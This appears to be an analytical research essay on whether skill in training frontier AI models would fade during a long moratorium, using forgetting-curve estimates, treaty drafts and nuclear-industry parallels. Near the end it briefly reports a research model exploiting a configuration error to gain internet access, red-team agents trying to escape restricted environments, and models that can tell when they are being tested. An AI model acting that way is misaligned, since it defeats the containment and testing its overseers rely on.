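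Neither case shows that a lack of tacit skill held the company back. Weak management or a poor choice of goals could also have done so, and Apple may simply have preferred to buy. Meta's recovery is more informative. It spent much of 2025 hiring researchers from its rivals, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Epoch placed about one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from the month before. Meta could apparently buy what it lacked within about a year, largely by hiring people, but only because its rivals employed experienced people at the time.

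### What AI systems change

AI models now do part of the work of training their successors. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and the second relies on ratings made by its own models. Humans still supervised Claude on the tasks it led. The share of code is a poor measure of expertise, since a few lines can be much harder to get right than thousands of routine ones.

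Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents more independently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, researchers may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question, and newer models have since appeared. Still, the result suggests that AI systems have acquired engineering skill sooner than the judgment of what counts as a good answer.

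METR found something similar in the GPT-2 contest, where four of the records set by April 2026 named an AI agent as a contributor. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but considered this weak evidence because recent human contributions looked similar and it was unclear how much people had worked with the agents. One agent found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a fault that human contributors had missed for months.

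A model can also store know-how. Models learn from published papers and code, so they already contain much of the explicit knowledge of their own field. A company could also train one on its internal messages, experiment logs and corrections to code. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which an AI assistant learned the habits of the most productive workers and passed them on to others. Novices became 34% more productive, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. If the same approach works for training models, newcomers could ask questions of a model trained on the company's experience long after its experts had left, and no nuclear plant had anything comparable in 1990.

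Such a store would have gaps, because a model can learn only from what leaves some trace, so it would miss a hunch that an engineer never typed. People may also lack the knowledge to spot the model's mistakes. In another study that Brookings describes, management consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI on a task the AI could not solve, because they followed its confident wrong answers. This danger is probably greater in training frontier models than in customer service, because training involves problems that nobody has met before.

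AI systems could also interrupt the supply of experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model in which junior workers learn tacit skills by doing routine tasks alongside experts. When firms automate those tasks, they gain immediately, but fewer juniors become experts. AI assistants partly make up for the missing skill, but they also give juniors less reason to acquire it. An AI company in which Claude writes most of the code could face this problem even without a moratorium. Engineers who no longer track down their own bugs may not develop the memory that helped Hugging Face recognise its shuffling fault.

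### How training differs from building reactors and warheads

Software can be copied exactly, so a copy of a model's weights is a working model, and a copy of its training code is the procedure itself. Collins's builders could not build a laser from a drawing alone. If an engineer's change makes the code worse, she can restore the old version and introduce one change at a time. Y-12 could not do this with Fogbank because its old production line no longer existed.

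Saved code still depends on the hardware and software around it. Most of Hugging Face's problems began when something around its tested methods changed, such as the length of the run, the program that supplied the data or the number of chips that shared the model. A team that returned to old code after several years would have new chips and new versions of the libraries, and might meet a problem like the Fogbank impurity. This problem would be easier to solve than Fogbank's, because engineers can keep a complete copy of the old software, and perhaps some of the old chips, for comparison.

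Trials are also much shorter in AI than in nuclear construction. Vogtle Unit 3 took more than ten years to build, so a person could see only a few such projects through in a career. Hugging Face advises teams to build a new model every two or three months, and they can run smaller experiments in hours. If skill comes mainly from repetition, an AI team could regain in a year or two the level of skill that a reactor builder would need decades to regain.

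The largest training runs are an exception. GPT-4.5 was a two-year project, and even a rich company can afford few projects that size. Engineers can practice some skills, such as coping with the early failures of a new generation of chips, only on these runs. They can learn the rest of the job on small models, but for these skills they are closer to the position of reactor builders, who get few chances to practice.

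Failures in training usually show up sooner and do less harm. At Vogtle, about a year passed before anyone reported the badly spaced cables, and weapons designers can no longer fully test their judgment. Hugging Face noticed its worst mistake about two days into a smooth run and lost only the computing it had used by then.

The SmolLM3 team noticed the problem because it had an older model for comparison. SmolLM3 had kept improving throughout, but more slowly than it should have. A team building the most capable model has no better model to compare it with, so it must rely on predictions of how good the model should be. If those predictions are too low, the team may accept a mediocre result without realising that anything went wrong.

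## Would training know-how decay during a long AI moratorium

Nobody appears to have published a study of how quickly the skill of training frontier models would fade if people stopped using it. The nearest work, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), considers how inspectors could catch a country that secretly continued banned research. It notes that few people have the skills needed to advance the frontier, but doesn't discuss whether they would lose those skills without practice. Any answer is therefore an inference from how training works today and from what happened to reactor builders, weapons designers and aircraft workers.

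### Four kinds of halt

How much skill faded would depend on what work the moratorium still allowed. It might only cap the computing power used to train a model. It might ban all frontier training, or ban the research behind it as well. Governments could even withdraw the strongest existing models.

A compute ceiling is the mildest option. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would set one. According to Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, an open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies for a similar but shorter measure, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

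Under a ceiling on training compute, teams could keep practising small but complete training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations per run. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 used about a fifth of that, while GPT-5 probably used about sixty times the limit. Engineers could go on choosing data, tracking down bugs and designing reinforcement-learning tasks, but they would get no practice at coordinating hundreds of people on one run or coping with the early failures of a huge cluster of new chips.

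A ban on all frontier training would also stop companies from building a leading model with less computing power, or from improving an existing one through reinforcement learning. They could still run old models for customers, and researchers could test ideas on small ones. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, which found that about half of the technical innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. But experienced developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and during the ban researchers could not find out which, much like weapons designers who cannot run tests.

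MIRI's draft treaty would also require signatories to prevent research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on better AI chips. They could not fund, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so a computing ceiling alone would soon be too high. Of these restrictions, the ban on teaching and supervising would matter most for tacit knowledge. In his later paper, Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level under such a treaty, though he calls the figure speculative.

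Even so, the draft would preserve some practical skill. It allows AI for specific purposes, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. It also lets developers train general models below the ceiling, although inspectors would check that the larger runs used only approved methods. Engineers could keep using old training methods without practising how to find better ones. A stricter research ban might prohibit even the use of old methods.

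The draft treaty leaves existing models in service. Withdrawing the strongest ones would take away a useful assistant and a store of the field's know-how. A withdrawal would also be hard to enforce because, as *We need a hardware moratorium now* points out, nobody can recall leaked or published weights. Scher and colleagues estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ calculations by mid-2025, and thought it infeasible to stop people from using the many with public weights. Since the best open models trail the closed ones by only months, a withdrawal might remove little of this help and know-how unless governments also controlled the chips that run the models.

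The table gives a rough guess at what would survive each kind of halt if nobody made a special effort to preserve skills.

| | Still practised | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | Small complete runs, research, evaluation | Almost everything | Small-run skill, but few intact teams for large runs | Small-run skill, and older staff who remember large runs | Small-run skill, files and models |
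| Ban on frontier training | Small experiments, running old models | Files, models and most teams | Research skill, and former trainers in other jobs | Research skill, and files that need adapting to new chips | Research skill, and any files and models that somebody has maintained |
| Research ban | Narrow AI, and perhaps old methods below a ceiling | Files, models and people, but few teams | Files, models and rusty experts | Files and models, with experts long out of practice | Archives and a few retired experts |
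| Research ban with the strongest models withdrawn | Narrow AI and weaker models | Files, people and locked-away weights | Files, locked-away weights and rusty experts | Files and weights that few people know how to use | Archives, if anyone kept them, and public weights |

Retirement would be a small problem at first. A researcher who was 30 when the halt began would be 40 after ten years and 60 after thirty. In the first decade, most of the loss would come from teams breaking up and people getting out of practice, and many of those people could still be called back.

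### A worked example

The forgetting equation can estimate this loss, although the inputs are assumptions. Suppose that people who stop practising retain 80% of their tacit know-how each year, more than the 61% Benkard found at Lockheed. Suppose also that the progress ratio is 80%, as in aircraft building, and that explicit know-how never decays. Unit cost here means the computing and staff time needed to produce a model of a given quality.

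After ten years, about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the tacit know-how remains. If 80 of the original 100 units were explicit, about 82 units remain (80 + 20 × 0.11) and cost has risen by about 7%. If only 20 were explicit, about 29 units remain and cost has risen by about 50%.

| Length of halt | Rise in cost if 80% is explicit | If 50% is explicit | If 20% is explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 3% | 6% |
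| 5 years | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| 10 years | 7% | 21% | 50% |
| 30 years | 7% | 25% | 68% |

In a long halt, the explicit share matters most because it limits how far cost can rise. If 80% of the know-how is explicit, cost cannot rise more than about 7%, even if everyone forgets the rest at once. If only 20% is explicit, the retention rate also matters a good deal. Cost then rises 13% over ten years if people retain 95% of the rest each year, and 66% at Benkard's rate.

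Nobody has measured the explicit share for AI training, and it probably depends on the goal. A team rebuilding the last model from before the halt would have the code, data and settings, so 80% might be about right. A team training a model many times larger would need judgment that the files don't contain, so 20% might be closer.

The assumption that files keep their full value is also doubtful, because software changes and fewer people can interpret them over time. If files lose 5% of their value each year, the ten-year rise in the 80% case is about 25% rather than 7%.

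Continued practice has the opposite effect. Suppose experience had levelled off before the halt. If permitted work then gave people half as much relevant practice as before, the ten-year rise in the 20% case would be about 15% instead of 50%. If they had no practice during the halt, three years of work at the old pace afterwards would bring the 50% down to about 16%.

### Reasons to expect decay

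Very few people may hold the most important skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based partly on a count of the contributors that six developers named for their models. They think probably only hundreds of these people are critical to frontier development. David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". His figure is one manager's opinion, but it is not far above the 50 to 80 good weapons designers the United States once had. If a few dozen such people moved permanently to finance or biotechnology, the loss could be serious.

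In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that if people expected a ban to last more than a few years, students would be less likely to enter the field and researchers more likely to leave it. He thinks investors could come back soon after the ban ended, but companies would need longer to recruit experienced people again.

Anyone who did enter the field would learn on small models. Some faults appear only in long or large runs, as Hugging Face found with SmolLM3. Ten years into a moratorium, a new engineer might never have seen such a fault, and her teachers would not have seen one since it began. The first weapons designers to train after 1992 at least worked beside people who had recently carried out tests.

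Old training code might not run properly on newer chips, and a company with no legal use for it would have little reason to keep it up to date. MIRI's draft would reduce the hardware problem, because its ban on better chip designs would keep new chips similar to the old ones.

### Reasons to expect skill to last

If a moratorium allowed small-scale work, many people would keep practicing most of the job. A company would also have time before the halt to save its whole software environment, some of its chips, the logs of its failed runs, and the discussions in which staff worked out what had gone wrong.

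Enforcing a moratorium could also preserve knowledge. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check that countries are complying with a research ban. One is to make AI companies keep records of their code changes and computing jobs. Another is to have inspectors review training code for new methods, which would require them to know the old methods well. A treaty organisation might therefore employ experts for decades, somewhat as the weapons laboratories have, though Scher expects software to do much of the reviewing.

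Former researchers would need other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for keeping track of them. From 1994, the center helped to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not spread weapons skills. A similar scheme for AI would aim to stop researchers from doing banned work, but it might also keep them close enough to the field to return to it.

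Governments could also let one project continue. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask under what conditions a highly secure and monitored project could operate during a global moratorium. Such a project would resemble stockpile stewardship, except that its staff could still test their predictions with real training runs. It would preserve skill better than any archive, but rival governments would have to believe that the host country was not using it to gain an advantage.

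Language models may be able to record some tacit knowledge before experts leave. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer from experts' decisions what the experts know but struggle to explain, and can help teach it to novices. The method needs a record of many decisions, and there are too few of the largest training runs to provide one, so it might work better for routine debugging.

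Relearning should also be much quicker than in reactor building, because a team can complete a small training run in weeks. If chips had become cheaper during the halt, each failed attempt would cost less, so a returning team could afford more of them.

For a halt of one or two years, the reasons to expect training skill to last are clearly stronger than the reasons to expect it to decay. The same is probably true at five years if people can still train small models. After ten years of a strict research ban, companies could have lost much of their judgment about very large training runs, but a well-funded team could probably rebuild most of it within a few years. The evidence is too thin to predict what would happen after thirty years, when much would depend on whether anyone had maintained the archives.

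### If AI systems hold the skill

Human forgetting would matter less if AI systems could do the work. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research and development, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Until then, a secret project needs both experts and computing power, but afterwards it would need only computing power. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* similarly argues that a pause becomes harder to enforce if research that used to require a team of PhDs requires only one person in a garage with the latest model. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that automating AI research could leave governments unable to restrict it at all.

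A model's weights don't deteriorate with disuse, but people who delegate their work to a model may lose their skills, even before a moratorium begins. In an economic analysis by Daron Acemoglu and others, summarized by MIT, very accurate AI agents discourage people from learning for themselves, and public knowledge collapses if it falls below a tipping point. They recommend a temporary moratorium on such agents while people rebuild that knowledge, followed by a permanent limit on the agents' accuracy. This is a theoretical result about knowledge in general, so it doesn't show that AI engineers are losing their skills.

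If the same thing did happen in AI companies, it would matter a great deal when governments withdrew the models. If models had been doing most of the training work for several years before governments switched them off, companies would be left with engineers who had supervised the work without doing it, and a later restart could be very slow. An earlier withdrawal would force engineers to do whatever work was still legal themselves, so they might keep more of their skill than under a milder ban that let them go on delegating.

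Delegating work to AI agents could also improve a company's records, because an agent's instructions, commands and intermediate results can all be logged. The company could therefore end up with more complete records even as its staff became less skilled. The logs would show what an agent had tried and whether it worked, but not always why it worked or failed.

### Safety and evaluation skills

The people who make AI systems safe and test them for dangerous abilities need practice too. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that safety research depends on trying ideas on capable models and correcting what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 in 2020, she says, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and produced mostly theory, much of it misleading. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and plausible but false ideas to survive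 because nobody could test them.

Her argument was stronger when GPT-4 was the best model available for such work. Safety researchers now have much more capable systems to study, and most kinds of moratorium would let them continue. A moratorium might even help them for a while, since companies now replace models so often that nobody has years to investigate one thoroughly.

Evaluators would be in a more difficult position, because they learn what hidden abilities and cheating look like partly by testing new models. After ten years with the same models, they might know those models very well and still miss a problem in a new one. Like weapons designers, they could become overconfident without noticing. Scher says the field already lacks reliable tests for models that can tell when they are being tested. MIRI's draft would have inspectors evaluate new models below its ceiling, which would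 give them some practice, but only on fairly weak systems.

Governments might want frontier training skills to fade, for the same reason that Ritchie sees the erosion of weapons expertise as useful for disarmament. But they would want to keep safety skills. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had built up a record of success over several years. The two kinds of skill overlap, however. Someone who has never watched a large training run may not know which warning signs to look for, so governments might have to let some safety researchers train models to keep them competent.

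### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026, but the pauses are poor evidence about long-term decay. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. Other companies' pauses that year were also partial and lasted only weeks.

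If people retain 80% of their tacit know-how each year, they would lose less than 1% of it in 11 days without practice. That loss would be too small to detect in the results of a training run. OpenAI also kept working on the systems around its models. It strengthened their defences and fixed flaws that it found by having teams of AI agents try to break out of restricted environments. The closest parallel is a strike at an aircraft factory, after which the same workers return to the same jobs.

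A company could get some useful evidence from a pause by comparing the number of faults its teams met in the first weeks after restarting with the number in the weeks before the pause. No company appears to have published such counts. Even a careful comparison would show little about the effect of losing staff, because a pause of a few weeks gives people no reason to leave.

### Would an overhang outlast the skill to use it?

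Belrose expects a pause to create a large overhang. She assumes computing power per dollar would keep doubling every two and a half years, which would give developers 16 times as much computing power for the same money after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Lifting the pause gradually would shrink the overhang, but she doubts politicians would manage this well.

Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which a technology stopped improving for outside reasons and then caught up quickly. He found one partial example, the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the old trend, and then progress stopped again. *Are there examples of overhang for other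 technologies*, a LessWrong discussion of his review, mentions the US Navy between the world wars as another possible case, though other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

Loss of talent is only one of the explanations he suggests. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In the 1970s, for example, scientists replaced a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. Chip makers would also have less reason to improve AI chips if their main customers could not use them for training. He concludes that AI progress would be more likely to resume at a similar or slower pace than to jump ahead.

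A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The objection is reasonable, because a developer with 16 times the computing power could probably do better even with old methods. The lack of clear past cases makes a sudden jump less likely, but AI may not behave like the technologies in Heninger's graphs.

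The worked example suggests that forgetting alone would not cancel such an overhang. If cost per result rose by 50% over ten years, Belrose's 16-fold gain would shrink to about 11-fold. Lost skill would have a bigger effect if it made very large runs fail outright and teams needed a year or two to work up to them.

Lost skill would slow AI development even less if the moratorium were not global. Belrose expects some researchers to work for laboratories in countries that had not joined, perhaps remotely, and others to continue illegally. Both groups would stay in practice while law-abiding researchers lost their skills. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett notes that some moratoriums, such as those on human cloning, may last until governments can no longer enforce them. If an AI ban ended that way, the first people to train new models could be those who had kept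 working during the ban.

How much a jump should count against a pause is a separate question. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people often don't say whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful or only less helpful than it seems. Losing part of the time gained would be a reason to expect less from a pause. Showing that a pause did harm also requires showing that the jump was dangerous enough to outweigh the extra years of safety research and preparation.

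Training know-how would decay most under the kind of treaty that left the smallest overhang. Under a compute ceiling, chips and ideas would keep improving and most people would stay in practice, so forgetting would do little to slow the restart. Under MIRI's draft, factories could keep making chips, but research into better chips and training methods would stop and many researchers would leave the field.
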